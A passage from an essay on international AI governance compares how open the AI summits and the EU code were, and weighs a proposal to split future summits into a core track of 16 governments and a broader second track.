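| EU code, 2024–25 | About 1,000 participants | Thirteen experts, with the Commission's approval | In three drafts, then the final version |

Opening the two summits mostly meant that more people attended, though Paris also shared some of the preparation. Australia sat on the steering committee and working groups there, which its Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits with leading the summit's outcomes. Hickok and colleagues found that those groups' impact varied. Only the EU code gave people outside government and the companies a regular chance to comment on the wording, and the experts still decided which comments to accept.

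The code also demands more than the Paris or New Delhi texts, mainly because a law already required companies to act and a regulator would check whether they had. Openness mattered less, since the same thousand people working on a summit declaration would probably have produced something much weaker.

Too much else changed between the summits to measure the effect of attendance. Britain wanted to discuss extreme risks, France wanted investment, and India wanted wider access to AI. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden, refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Trump took office, and endorsed the New Delhi text. Small meetings have produced vague texts too, such as the Dumfries House principles. A fairer test would keep the host and subject the same and vary only who could see and amend the draft.

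### A core group and a second track

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed in their memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the summits be divided into two tracks, to keep wide participation without losing the focus on advanced AI.

Track 1 would cover the governance of the most capable systems. Governments would qualify through criteria such as their country's AI capability, concentration of experts, regulation, and jurisdiction over leading developers. The memo suggests 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Leading AI companies could attend as observers.

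Track 2 would include a broader set of countries and explore how AI could serve the public interest. The host would set its agenda and invite guests, and a steering committee of Track 1 members could propose other guests. Political declarations would focus on Track 1.

Hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in the region whose turn it was could bid, and the core group would choose the host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would work together on a multi-year roadmap. A small permanent staff would keep records, and smaller meetings would take place between the annual summits.

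A shared roadmap would make it harder for a new host to drop earlier commitments. Governments in Seoul promised to work on risk thresholds for Paris, but France, the next host, had different interests and let the subject drop. With a roadmap, it would at least have had to explain why. Hickok and colleagues, who want a much more open process, also complain that the summit series has no secretariat, no way to track commitments and no predictable choice of hosts.

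Unlike the memo, they want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate together in "mingled tracks" rather than separate ones. Velasco and colleagues admit that basing membership on criteria could look "elitist", but argue that a smaller group can reach agreements more easily and that poorer countries already have a place in global institutions with a broader remit. Their argument has some merit, because only a few governments can order a frontier developer to stop.

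Still, the suggested core is narrower than Bletchley. Its 16 members all took part there, but 13 other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration would lose their places, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. No African or Latin American country would remain, so neither region would have an eligible host when its turn came. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, isn't on the list either. The memo calls for regular reviews of the criteria, but the criteria favour countries that already have companies and experts. Okolo and Raji make a similar complaint about the OECD's AI principles and other frameworks that have gained support without involving most Global Majority countries.

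The division between companies and civil society is harder to defend. The memo recommends observer seats for companies in the government negotiations, on the grounds that they build the systems, but recommends none for unions or rights groups. Track 1 could admit a few of these groups as observers on the same terms and publish its draft a month before ministers sign. Neither change would add a government to the core group or give anyone a new veto.
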